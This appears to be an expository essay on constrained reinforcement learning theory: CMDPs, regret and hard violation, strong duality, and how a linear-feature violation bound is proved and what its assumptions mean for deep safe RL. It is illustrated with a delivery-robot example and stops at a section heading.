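# The assumptions behind constrained reinforcement learning theory with function approximation, and what becomes of them in deep safe reinforcement learning

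## Constrained decision problems and what a guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, and limits how much of it the program may accumulate. The limit usually represents safety. For example, a car should arrive quickly while staying on the road and away from other cars.

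Research on this problem includes theorems that bound how far a learning algorithm will exceed its limit, and experiments in which engineers train neural networks on constrained tasks. The two share a vocabulary, but the theorems rest on assumptions about the problem and the learner that a neural network need not satisfy. The theorems therefore may not explain why the networks stay within their limits when they do.

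### The constrained Markov decision process

At any moment, a delivery robot in an office building is in a *state*, which covers where it is, what it is carrying and where the people around it are. It chooses an *action*, such as rolling forward or waiting. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to. An *episode* is one working day, divided into H steps. A *policy* π assigns a probability to each action in every state and at every step; a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action.

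Every parcel delivered earns a reward of 1 and every collision incurs a cost of 1. Let R(π) be the expected total reward of an episode under policy π, and C(π) the expected total cost. With a budget of b collisions a day, the task is to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b.

This is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) uses the same form of constraint, but its main objective is also a cost to be minimised. Many other papers require a utility to reach a threshold, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.

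The budget applies to the day's total, so a bad minute is acceptable if the rest of the day makes up for it. This is sometimes the right requirement. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone, which can keep flying after a short burst of high power use but not with an empty battery. The budget also applies to the average over possible days, so a policy that averages exactly two collisions a day can have days with none and days with four.

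### Regret and two ways of counting violations

The learning algorithm does not know the building in advance. It picks a policy π₁, runs it for one episode, looks at what happened, picks π₂, and so on for K episodes. Let π⋆ be the best policy that meets the budget. Three sums then describe how the learning went:

- Regret = Σₖ [R(π⋆) − R(πₖ)], the reward lost along the way.
- Cumulative violation = Σₖ [C(πₖ) − b], in which a day under budget offsets a day over it.
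- Hard violation = Σₖ max(0, C(πₖ) − b), in which nothing offsets anything.

Suppose the robot has two routes. The lobby is fast and crowded, and averages 10 deliveries and 3 collisions a day. The back corridor averages 6 deliveries and 1 collision. The budget is b = 2 collisions a day on average. The best policy within the budget chooses a route by a fair coin toss each morning, and averages 8 deliveries and 2 collisions. Now suppose the algorithm instead alternates between the routes for four days.

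| Day | Route | Expected deliveries | Expected collisions | Regret | Violation | Hard violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lobby | 10 | 3 | −2 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | Corridor | 6 | 1 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | Lobby | 10 | 3 | −2 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | Corridor | 6 | 1 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | | 32 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The robot's regret and cumulative violation are both zero, yet it exceeded its limit on two days out of four. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about policies that alternate in this way, and adds that driving very carefully tomorrow does not undo crashing a car into a wall today.

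Typical theorems bound regret and violation by some constant times √K, where K is the number of episodes. This growth is sublinear, so the bound on the average per episode shrinks as K increases. If the constant is 10, the total violation is at most 100 over 100 episodes, or 1 per episode, and at most 1,000 over 10,000 episodes, or 0.1 per episode. These guarantees therefore describe long runs of learning and allow considerable violation early on.

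The kind of violation a theorem bounds depends on the algorithm. For problems small enough to list every state, Efroni and colleagues bounded hard violation for algorithms that solve a linear program in every episode. For algorithms that use a Lagrange multiplier, which are closer to what practitioners run, they could bound only cumulative violation, and they left open whether a stronger bound was possible. Four years later, Müller and colleagues showed that it was, with a multiplier-based algorithm whose hard violation grows sublinearly, also for problems of this size. Kitamura and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee, that with high probability no episode violates the constraint, but their algorithm starts from a known safe policy.

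Even hard violation is weaker than its name suggests, because it measures expected cost. A robot that tosses the coin every morning follows a policy with an expected cost of exactly 2 each day, so its hard violation is zero. A robot that alternates by the calendar adds 1 to its hard violation every second day. Yet both robots drive through on about half of all days, with an average of three collisions each time.

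### The Lagrangian and strong duality

The standard way to handle a budget is to turn it into a price. Choose a number λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, and charge it for every unit of cost:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − b).

This function is the Lagrangian. For a fixed λ, maximising it over policies is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward at each step is the original reward minus λ times the cost, so any standard algorithm can be used. A policy within the budget scores at least R(π) on the Lagrangian for every λ ≥ 0. The best Lagrangian score at any such λ is therefore an upper bound on the return of any policy within the budget. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises this bound, and *strong duality* holds when the minimum equals the constrained optimum.

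For the robot, the lobby scores 10 − λ and the corridor scores 6 + λ. The larger of the two scores is smallest at λ = 2, where both equal 8. The coin-tossing policy also earns 8, so the gap is zero.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that strong duality holds over the set of all randomised policies, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly under the budget (Slater's condition). The usual textbook argument does not apply because it needs concavity or convexity, and R and C are neither concave nor convex functions of the policy. The proof instead represents each policy by a record of how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less. Reward and cost are linear in this record, and the set of records is convex because, for any two policies, there is a third whose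 record is exactly the average of theirs. The problem over policies therefore becomes a linear program over records. Altman had earlier used paired linear programs of this kind in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* and showed that, under suitable conditions, their optimal values are equal.

The result depends on allowing all randomised policies. If the robot cannot randomise, the best it can do within budget is to take the corridor every day, for 6 deliveries. The dual value is still 8, so the gap is 2. Restricting the policies to those that a given neural network can represent also shrinks the set, and may open a gap for the same reason. The result also depends on a single fixed transition model. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample with a positive gap,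 in which the policy must cope with a range of transition probabilities. The gap closes when the range shrinks to a single value.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Without a constraint, some deterministic policy is always optimal. With a cost budget, the optimal policy may have to be random. The budget generally falls between the costs of two deterministic policies, one that earns more reward but slightly exceeds the budget and one that earns less but stays under it. Only a random mixture of the two meets the budget exactly.

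An optimal policy needs little randomness. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* gives the matching result for long-run averages, where it is never necessary to randomise in more states than there are constraints. A robot with one collision budget can therefore act optimally while behaving deterministically in all but one state.

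A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), notes that randomisation raises questions of accountability in applications such as autonomous driving. The same post shows that avoiding randomisation can be computationally hard. Deciding whether any deterministic policy satisfies a set of constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly on every large problem.

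Randomisation also means that maximising the Lagrangian may not find the optimal policy, even with the correct multiplier λ. At λ = 2, the lobby, the corridor and every mixture of them score 8, so the maximiser could be "lobby every day", which breaks the budget. Below 2 the lobby alone scores highest, and above 2 the corridor does, so no multiplier singles out the coin toss. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three locations, where an agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much as possible at a base between them. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the rewards is guaranteed to produce that policy.

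Primal-dual methods alternate between improving the policy at the current λ and updating λ, rather than fixing λ in advance. They raise λ if the cost was above the budget and lower it if the cost was below. Suppose λ starts at 1.95, the robot takes the better route each day, and λ then changes by a tenth of the difference between the cost and the budget. On day one the robot takes the lobby, the cost is 1 over budget, and λ rises to 2.05. On day two it takes the corridor, the cost is 1 under budget, and λ falls back to 1.95. This cycle repeats forever and produces the pattern in the table above. Müller and colleagues attribute the weakness of the earlier bounds to this kind of oscillation in the method itself, and cite experiments in which others observed it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run behaviour of such a scheme can satisfy the constraints and come close to the best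 reward, but they warn that one cannot stop at some round and claim that its policy is close to optimal.

### Large state spaces and function approximation

All this is manageable when a computer can store a table with one entry for each state and action. The robot's problem is too large for that. If the building has 10,000 floor cells, the positions of the robot and ten people alone make 10⁴⁴ combinations. The hard-violation bounds of Efroni and colleagues grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of states. That square root is 10²² here, which makes the bounds useless. The linear programs also grow with the number of states.

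The remedy is function approximation, which replaces the table with estimates chosen from a *function class*, a set of functions described by a manageable number of parameters. The learner mainly estimates a *critic*, a function that takes a state and an action and returns the expected future reward, or the expected future cost, under a policy. A cost critic for the robot might return 0.4 for turning left at a busy corner, meaning 0.4 further collisions on average before the end of the day. Because the critic generalises, the robot can estimate the cost at a corner it has never seen in quite that arrangement, though the estimate may be wrong.

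The simplest critic is a linear model on features. A designer supplies a list of d numbers that describe each state and action, such as the robot's speed or its distance from the nearest person, and the critic is a weighted sum of them. Learning means finding the d weights. *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2020) studies CMDPs whose transitions, rewards and utilities are linear in given features. It proves that both regret and cumulative violation are at most of order d·H^2.5·√T, up to logarithmic factors, where T = HK is the total number of steps. The bound does not depend on the number of states, so it holds even when there are infinitely many.

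A neural network is a more flexible function class. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights in all the layers together, so in effect the network learns its own features. This helps when engineers have no good list of features to supply, but it also means that a theorem about a fixed list of features does not apply to a network without further argument.

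Critics usually learn through an operation called the *Bellman backup*, which turns an estimate of value at the next step into an estimate at the current step. If the robot's current move has an expected cost of 0.1 and the critic estimates an expected cost of 0.5 from the next state onwards, the backup gives 0.6.

### The five assumptions

The theorems for large state spaces draw on five assumptions. *Realizability* means the function class contains the true value functions that the algorithm must estimate, such as the one giving the robot's expected number of collisions. *Bellman completeness* means the backup of every function in the class is also in the class. *Known cost features* means the cost is a weighted sum of features that the algorithm has from the start. A *known Slater margin* means some policy stays under the budget by an amount ζ > 0 (for the robot ζ = 1, thanks to the corridor),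 and the algorithm receives ζ, or a lower bound on it, as an input. A *planning oracle* is a subroutine assumed to solve the optimisation problem that arises in each round, however much computation that takes.

Theorems differ in which of these they use. Ding and colleagues, for example, take the features and the margin as given but do not use an oracle.

### The practice to compare with the theory

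In Lagrangian deep safe reinforcement learning, one neural network represents the policy and others are critics for reward and cost. The multiplier λ rises while the measured cost is above the budget and falls while it is below. A common example is PPO-Lagrangian, which adds such a multiplier to PPO, a standard policy-training algorithm. Engineers usually deploy the last policy that training produces.

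## How a standard violation bound is proved and where each assumption enters

*Provably Efficient Model-Free Constrained RL with Linear Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, 2022) proves a bound typical of the field, using four of the five assumptions. Its algorithm has the same main parts as Lagrangian deep safe reinforcement learning, but its critics are linear in features given in advance. The paper constrains a utility, which can be converted to a cost by subtracting it from 1 at each step.

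### The linear CMDP

A CMDP is linear if there is a known list of d features φ(x, a) such that, for every state x, action a, next state x′ and step h,

P_h(x′ | x, a) = ⟨φ(x, a), μ_h(x′)⟩,

r_h(x, a) = ⟨φ(x, a), θ_r,h⟩ and c_h(x, a) = ⟨φ(x, a), θ_c,h⟩.

The angle brackets denote a weighted sum of the d features. P_h is the probability of the next state, and r_h and c_h are the reward and cost, both between 0 and 1. The learner knows φ but not the weights μ and θ.

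The condition on transitions is the strongest of the three. The expected value of any function V at the next state is the sum of P_h(x′ | x, a)·V(x′) over x′, which equals the inner product of φ(x, a) and a vector that does not depend on x or a. The Bellman backup of every function is therefore linear in φ, even if the function itself is not. This gives Bellman completeness. It also gives realizability, because the true reward and cost critics of every policy are linear in φ.

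Any problem with finitely many states and actions is linear if each state-action pair has its own feature, but then d equals the number of state-action pairs. With fewer features, linearity is restrictive. Suppose the features for waiting at a junction are the average of those for turning left and turning right. The next-state distribution after waiting must then be the average of the distributions after the two turns, so a waiting robot would end up in the left corridor half the time and in the right corridor the other half. A waiting robot actually stays where it is, so the designer needs different features.

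### The theorem

The theorem assumes a linear CMDP with finitely many actions and a policy that stays under the budget by ζ. After K episodes of H steps, or T = KH steps in total, the following bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − p:

Regret ≤ κ₁·ι·√(d³H³T) + ξ·√(HT)

Violation ≤ κ₂·ι·(2(1 + ξ)/ξ)·√(d³H³T)

Here κ₁ and κ₂ are absolute constants, ι is a logarithmic factor in d, T, 1/p and the number of actions, and ξ = 2H/ζ is the algorithm's upper limit on λ. The violation is cumulative, with negative totals counted as zero.

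Since T = KH, the main term in both bounds is d^1.5·H²·√K. Halving the margin ζ doubles the second regret term, 2H²√K/ζ, but the factor 2(1 + ξ)/ξ in the violation bound equals 2 + ζ/H, which always lies between 2 and 3.

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2019) obtained regret of order √(d³H³T) for the same kind of problem without a constraint in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. The constraint therefore changes the order of the regret only through the margin term.

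### The algorithm

Each episode has four parts.

1. The algorithm fits the two critics by least squares, working backwards from step H. For every past visit to a step, the target for the reward critic is the observed reward plus the estimated reward from the next state onwards. The cost critic has the corresponding target.
2. It adds an exploration bonus to the reward estimate and subtracts the same bonus from the cost estimate. The bonus is β·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over past visits, and β is of order dH.
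3. It chooses actions by a softmax policy, with probabilities proportional to exp(α(Q_r − λQ_c)). Q_r and Q_c are the two adjusted critics. A large α puts nearly all the probability on the action with the best combined value.
4. It replaces λ by λ + η(Ĉ − b), where Ĉ is the estimated cost of the policy from the start of the episode and η is a step size, and then moves the result to the nearest point of the interval from 0 to ξ.

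If each state-action pair has its own feature, the bonus is β/√(n + 1) after n visits, so a pair with 99 visits gets a tenth of the bonus of an untried pair. The algorithm subtracts the bonus from the cost, so it treats an unfamiliar corner as safer than its data suggest and may send the robot there. The theorem's bound must therefore include any resulting collisions.

The algorithm needs no planning oracle. Least squares has a direct solution, and the softmax only requires a calculation for each available action.

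### Splitting regret and violation into three errors

Let R̂ₖ and Ĉₖ be the algorithm's estimates of the total reward and cost of its policy πₖ in episode k. For any number Y between 0 and ξ,

Regret + Y·Violation ≤ optimism gap + estimation error + multiplier error,

where Violation is the signed sum and

- optimism gap = Σₖ [(R(π⋆) − λₖC(π⋆)) − (R̂ₖ − λₖĈₖ)],
- estimation error = Σₖ (R̂ₖ − R(πₖ)) + Y·Σₖ (C(πₖ) − Ĉₖ),
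- multiplier error = Σₖ (Y − λₖ)(Ĉₖ − b).

Adding the three terms cancels the estimates and leaves the left-hand side plus Σₖ λₖ(b − C(π⋆)), where the sum over k is nonnegative because π⋆ meets the budget. The proof bounds each error in turn and then separates violation from regret.

### Step 1: optimism

The optimism gap is the true combined value of the best policy minus the algorithm's estimate for its own policy. If the estimates are optimistic and the algorithm always takes the action with the highest estimated combined value, the gap is at most zero. A softmax policy sometimes takes other actions, which loses a little value at each decision and at most KH·log|A|/α in total, where |A| is the number of actions. Ghosh and colleagues let α grow in proportion to K, which keeps this loss below 2H(1 + ξ + H) however long the algorithm runs.

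Optimism depends on Bellman completeness. The expected value of each least-squares target is a backup, and in a linear CMDP every backup is exactly linear in φ. The fit's only errors are therefore sampling noise and a small effect of regularisation, and the bonus is large enough to cover both. If some backup is not linear, the fit has a further error that may remain however much data is collected, while the bonus keeps shrinking. The algorithm may then settle on too low a value for the best policy and stop selecting it.

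The estimated value of the next state comes from the same data as the fit, so the proof has to control the noise for every value function that the algorithm might produce. To do this, it covers the set of possible value functions with a finite number of representatives, and there must not be too many of them.

The standard argument would fail if the robot always took the best action, because two nearly identical combined critics could then lead to very different cost values. A representative close to a combined critic might therefore be far off on cost. For example, if the choice of route is a single decision, the lobby has a combined value of 10 − 3λ and the corridor 6 − λ. At λ = 1.99 the lobby is better, with 4.03 against 4.01, and at λ = 2.01 the corridor is better, with 3.99 against 3.97. The best combined value has barely changed, but the cost of the chosen route has dropped from 3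 to 1. Under the softmax, the action probabilities change continuously, and the number of representatives stays manageable.

This step is easy to get wrong. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) calls the count a key technical challenge and gives a new technique for it, which also fixes an error in earlier work on constrained reinforcement learning.

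### Step 2: the sum of the bonuses

The estimation error is the gap between the optimistic estimates and the true values. It is at most a constant times the sum of the bonuses along the paths the algorithm took, plus a smaller term for the randomness in those paths. The bound is useful only if the sum of the bonuses grows more slowly than K.

The *elliptical potential* argument bounds the sum of the uncertainties over K visits. Suppose φ has length at most 1, and let u = φᵀΛ⁻¹φ be the squared uncertainty at a visit, before multiplying by β. Adding that visit to Λ multiplies the determinant of Λ by 1 + u. After K visits the determinant is at most (1 + K/d)^d, so the sum of log(1 + u) is at most d·log(1 + K/d). Since u ≤ 2·log(1 + u) for u between 0 and 1, the sum of the u values is at most 2d·log(1 + K/d). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of their square roots is then at most √(2dK·log(1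 + K/d)).

Each step of the episode therefore contributes about √(dK). Multiplying this by the H steps and by β, which is of order dH, gives the theorem's main term, d^1.5·H²·√K.

This argument needs a fixed, known φ of finite dimension, for costs as well as rewards. All visits enter Λ through the same features, so each one shrinks the bonus for later visits with similar features, and only a limited number can have a large bonus. If the features change during training, as they usually do in a neural network, the old Λ no longer measures how much data supports the current estimates. If the features leave out something that causes collisions, the cost critic can be wrong even where the bonus is tiny.

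### Step 3: the regret of the multiplier

The multiplier error compares the λₖ that the algorithm used with a fixed price Y. Write gₖ = Ĉₖ − b for the estimated overspend. Moving λ back into the interval from 0 to ξ never takes it further from a Y inside that interval, so

(λₖ₊₁ − Y)² ≤ (λₖ − Y)² + 2ηgₖ(λₖ − Y) + η²gₖ².

Summing over episodes, starting from λ₁ = 0 and using |gₖ| ≤ H, gives

Σₖ (Y − λₖ)gₖ ≤ Y²/(2η) + ηH²K/2.

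With η = ξ/(H√K), the right-hand side is at most ξH√K.

This step assumes only that the estimated overspend is bounded and that Y lies within the interval. It does not use the features, and it holds even if the cost critic is badly wrong. Suppose the critic estimates 2 collisions a day, which equals the budget, when the true average is 2.5. The update then leaves λ unchanged, and the multiplier error stays small while the robot exceeds its budget by half a collision every day. This excess is counted in the estimation error, where it adds up to K/2 after K days. A small multiplier error is therefore evidence that the true cost is within budget only if the cost critic is accurate.

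### Step 4: extracting the violation

Setting Y = 0 bounds the regret, and setting Y = ξ bounds Regret + ξ·Violation. The second bound does not yet limit the violation, because regret can be negative. A robot that takes the lobby every day has a regret of −2 and a violation of +1 per day. If ξ were 2, the sum would stay at zero however long the robot kept violating the constraint.

Strong duality limits how much reward overspending can buy. At the optimal multiplier λ⋆, no policy has a higher Lagrangian than the constrained optimum, so for every policy π

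R(π) − λ⋆(C(π) − b) ≤ R(π⋆).

Rearranging gives R(π⋆) − R(π) ≥ −λ⋆(C(π) − b). The inequality holds in each episode, and adding the episodes gives Regret ≥ −λ⋆·Violation.

Now suppose that Regret + ξ·Violation ≤ Δ, that the violation is positive, and that ξ ≥ 2λ⋆. Then

(ξ − λ⋆)·Violation ≤ Δ,

and because ξ − λ⋆ is at least ξ/2,

Violation ≤ 2Δ/ξ.

For the robot, λ⋆ = 2, so ξ = 4 is large enough. Each lobby day adds −2 + 4 = 2 to Regret + 4·Violation, so if that sum averages at most 0.1 per day, the average violation is at most 0.1/2 = 0.05. Replacing Δ with the bounds from the first three steps gives the violation bound in the theorem.

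The algorithm uses the known Slater margin ζ to set an upper limit on λ, which must be at least 2λ⋆ even though λ⋆ is unknown. A margin of ζ guarantees that λ⋆ ≤ H/ζ, so the limit is 2H/ζ. If an engineer overestimates ζ, the limit may be too low. With a limit of 1, the robot would choose the lobby at every permitted value of λ and never stop violating the constraint. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) similarly requires the limit in its primal-dual algorithm to exceed λ⋆.

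The step also needs the problem to stay the same across episodes, so that a single λ⋆ applies to all of them. If λ⋆ changed, violating the constraint in episodes where that gains a lot of reward could cancel against satisfying it with room to spare in episodes where that loses little, and the lower bound on regret would fail. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) points out that earlier violation analyses rely on fixed transitions and rewards. Its analysis of changing problems requires either a known limit on how much the constraint changes or a known margin that holds in every episode.

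### How large the bound is

Violation cannot exceed H per episode, so a bound above HK on the total over K episodes is uninformative. Even with all constants and logarithms set to 1, d^1.5·H²·√K falls below HK only when K exceeds d³H². With 50 features and 100 steps per episode, that threshold is 1.25 billion episodes, which would take the robot more than three million years at one episode a day.

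The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues shows how loose this bound is. They simulated a scheduler with two actions and a queue of up to nine jobs for 200,000 episodes of ten steps each. Regret grew roughly as √K. Cumulative violation oscillated, because λ did, and then approached zero. The problem has 20 state-action pairs and one feature for each, so d³H² is 800,000 and the simplified bound was still uninformative after 200,000 episodes. The worst-case bound therefore does not explain the good result. The experiment also cannot test the linearity assumption, because a problem with one feature per pair satisfies it automatically.

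In that experiment the algorithm aimed for slightly more than the constraint required, a technique the paper also analyses. Tightening the constraint slightly in every episode offsets the total violation that the theorem allows. For large enough K, the bound on cumulative violation becomes zero, and regret still grows as √K but with an extra factor of H. Kitamura and colleagues later obtained √K regret in linear CMDPs together with their stronger guarantee for every episode.

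### Two variations on the proof

OPDOP, an earlier algorithm by Ding and colleagues, uses a different linear structure, the *linear mixture* model, in which the probability of the next state is ⟨ψ(x, a, x′), θ_h⟩. The learner knows ψ and has to find only the d₁ numbers in θ_h. For example, the crowd in the robot's building might behave like an unknown blend of several known simulators. Neither this class nor the linear CMDP contains the other. OPDOP changes its policy gradually, multiplying the previous action probabilities by exp(α(Q_r − λQ_c)) after mixing in a little uniform randomness. This update replaces the small softmax loss in Step 1 with a term of order H^2.5·√(T·log|A|). The other three steps follow the same pattern, with the same limit of 2H/ζ on λ. Because OPDOP learns a model of the transitions, its proof avoids the difficulty with covering value functions that led Ghosh and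 colleagues to the softmax. OPDOP's bound of d·H^2.5·√T is smaller than Ghosh and colleagues' bound only when H² < d. OPDOP also has to compute an integral over all next states, either exactly or by sampling.

*Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) keeps the linear CMDP and its known features but lets an adversary choose a new loss function, the negative of a reward, before every episode. The learner sees the whole loss function afterwards. Costs still come from a fixed distribution, and the learner observes them only for the state-action pairs it visits. The argument for a fixed limit on λ fails when losses change, so the algorithm pulls λ towards zero at every update. Yu and colleagues prove that λ then stays of order H²/ζ, up to logarithms. Each unit of estimated overspend raises λ by η, so a small λ implies a small total overspend,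 and the proof does not need the extraction lemma. A policy with a positive margin must still exist, but the algorithm does not need to know ζ. However, the violation bound now contains a term proportional to 1/ζ.

Both of Yu and colleagues' bounds grow as K^(3/4) rather than √K. To keep λ from growing too large, the algorithm occasionally mixes its policy with a uniform one, and each mixing makes the set of possible value functions harder to cover. Mixing about K^(1/4) times increases the bonus by a factor of K^(1/4), so the sum of the bonuses grows as K^(3/4) instead of √K. For K = 10,000 episodes, that raises the bound from 100 to 1,000, ignoring constants. They leave open whether √K is possible in their setting.

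| Assumption | Proof step | Quantity controlled | In the linear mixture variant | In the adversarial variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realizability and Bellman completeness, through linear transitions | Optimism | Shortfall of the estimates below the value of the best policy | Replaced by transitions linear in known ψ | Kept |
| Known, fixed features for rewards and costs | Sum of the bonuses | Gap between estimated and true reward and cost | Kept | Kept |
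| Bounded rewards and costs | Regret of the multiplier | Error from using λₖ instead of a fixed price | Kept | Kept |
| Known Slater margin ζ | Extraction of violation | Reward that overspending can buy | Kept | Margin must exist but may be unknown |
| Same problem in every episode | Extraction of violation | Variation in λ⋆ between episodes | Kept | Dropped for losses, kept for transitions and the cost distribution |
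| Planning oracle | None | None | Not used, but requires an integral over next states | Not used |

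## Realizability and known features for costs

Ghosh and colleagues derive realizability from linear transitions, but a learner that only estimates values does not need linear transitions. Theorists have weakened the assumption in stages, mostly for unconstrained problems, and have found where efficient learning fails. Their negative results also apply to CMDPs, because an algorithm for constrained problems must work even when every action has zero cost, and zero cost is linear in any features.

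### From linear transitions to a linear optimal value

The action-value q^π(x, a) of a policy π is the true expected future reward that a critic estimates. In a linear CMDP, q^π is linear in the features φ for every policy π. The *qπ-realizability* assumption requires this linearity but not the condition on transitions. Formally, for every policy π there are weights w_π such that q^π(x, a) = ⟨φ(x, a), w_π⟩ for all states x and actions a.

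The features may now ignore differences that never affect a value. Suppose the robot can enter either of two one-way corridors that have the same length and risk, offer no choices inside, and meet at the far end. The two actions have the same value under every policy, so they can share a feature vector. Linear transitions would rule this out, because actions with the same features would need the same next-state distribution, and these two lead to different corridors.

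Weisz, György and Szepesvári (2023), in *Online RL in Linearly qπ-Realizable MDPs*, proved that such states account for the whole difference between the two assumptions. If the learner takes a fixed action in every state where the choice hardly matters, the remaining problem is a linear MDP. Their algorithm learns which states to skip and finds a near-optimal policy in a number of steps polynomial in d and H. It is computationally inefficient, and they left open whether any algorithm could do the same with polynomial computation. Efficient algorithms already existed for learners with a simulator that can return to earlier states.

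No learner runs every policy, so one could assume linear values only for some set of policies. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial qπ-Realizability*, showed that the problem can then be computationally hard, even with a simulator that accepts any state and action. For the set of greedy policies, which choose the action with the highest score under some linear scoring rule, finding a policy within 0.05 of the best one in the set is NP-hard. For softmax policies with linear scores, the running time must grow almost exponentially in d^(1/3), assuming a conjecture about how long randomised algorithms need to solve certain logic problems. Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm also follows softmax policies, although its scores include exploration bonuses. Assuming linear values only for such policies would probably not keep the computation manageable.

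The weakest assumption in this family requires only the optimal policy's action-value function, q⋆, to be linear. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting* (2021) points out that linear transitions imply this assumption, but the converse is false. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved that a planner may need exponentially many simulator queries under this assumption, at least of order e^(cd) for some constant c or 2^H, whichever is smaller. This holds even though only d weights are unknown and a planner that knew them could act optimally by taking the action with the highest value.

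In their construction, every state offers a huge number of actions whose feature vectors are nearly at right angles. The unknown weight vector equals the feature vector of one of these actions, and that action is better than the rest, which look almost identical. Its advantage shrinks over the episode and is exponentially small at the final step, the only one with random rewards. Roughly speaking, the planner must either search through the actions one by one or detect a tiny difference in noisy rewards.

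This construction needs exponentially many actions. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) proves a lower bound exponential in min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)) when the number of actions is only about min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)). With d = 10,000 features and H = 100 steps, that is ten actions, ignoring constants. Planning is feasible in some cases when the number of actions A is small and fixed. *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability* (Weisz, Amortila and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for problems where the optimal value of each state is linear in the features. The method's query count is polynomial in (dH/δ)^A, where δ is the permitted loss.

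The number of queries a planner needs can also depend on the features of states the agent can never reach. If the features represent both the optimal state values and the optimal action-values at every state, and the planner has all the features in advance, polynomially many queries suffice. If the features represent these values only at states reachable from the start, the exponential bound applies. Weisz and colleagues explain that features which are correct everywhere encode the shape of the reachable region, and that this shape is hard to discover. A neural network trained on visited states has no such information about states it has not visited.

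### What a constraint adds

In an unconstrained problem, q⋆ is enough to choose an action, but it may not be when there is a budget. At the correct multiplier, the robot's lobby and corridor routes have the same combined value of reward and cost, so that value does not determine how often to take each. To find the right mixture, a learner needs each policy's cost. Primal-dual methods need it for every policy they pass through, because the current policy's cost determines whether λ goes up or down.

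Tian, Yang and Szepesvári (2024), in *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in qπ-realizable Constrained MDPs*, assume qπ-realizability for both rewards and costs. For every policy, the reward action-values and the cost action-values must each lie within ω of a linear function of known features, at every state and action. Their algorithm runs policies from a small set of informative state-action pairs, averages the total reward and total cost that follow, and fits each by least squares. When ω = 0, it needs a number of simulator queries of order poly(d)/ε³, where d is the number of features, to return a mixture policy that meets the budget and comes within ε of the best reward. They do not assume linear transitions, but they need a simulator that can restart from any state already visited, whereas a robot in a real building cannot return to its state before a collision.

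Features that suit the reward may not suit the cost. Suppose the two one-way corridors from earlier take equally long, but one is empty and averages 0 collisions, while the other is full of people and averages 2. Entering either corridor still has the same reward value under every policy, so a shared feature vector remains exact for reward. A cost critic that uses the same vector must predict the same number of collisions for both corridors, so its prediction is off by at least 1 collision for one of them, however much data it has. A designer can fix this by adding features for the cost, which increases d, but has to know which features the cost depends on.

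### Three meanings of a known cost

Papers on constrained learning call a cost "known" in different senses, and the strength of their theorems depends on which one they mean.

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) assumes a *known cost function*, which lets the learner compute the cost of any state and action without trying it. The learner still has to estimate a policy's total cost because it does not know the transitions. The algorithm learns a model of the transitions and runs only policies whose predicted cost under that model, plus a margin for the model's possible error, stays within the budget. While the model is poor, the algorithm relies on a safe policy supplied in advance. With high probability, every policy it runs during exploration has an expected cost within the budget.

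With *known cost features*, as in a linear CMDP, the designer must know that the expected cost is a weighted sum of a few listed quantities, such as crowd density, but not the weights themselves, such as how much crowd density adds to the cost.

An *observed cost* is just a number received after each step. Deep safe reinforcement learning usually uses observed costs. A simulator returns a cost of 1 when something goes wrong, and the network has to learn from examples what caused it.

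A known cost function makes part of the realizability assumption unnecessary, as the Bellman backup for the cost action-value shows:

q_c(x, a) = c(x, a) + E[V_c(x′)].

With linear transitions, the second term of q_c, the expected future cost, is linear in φ whatever the cost function c is. A learner that can compute c exactly only has to fit that term, so c can be any function. If the learner only observes c, and c is not linear in φ, a linear fit to q_c has an error that more data will not remove.

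### A hazard zone with a sharp edge

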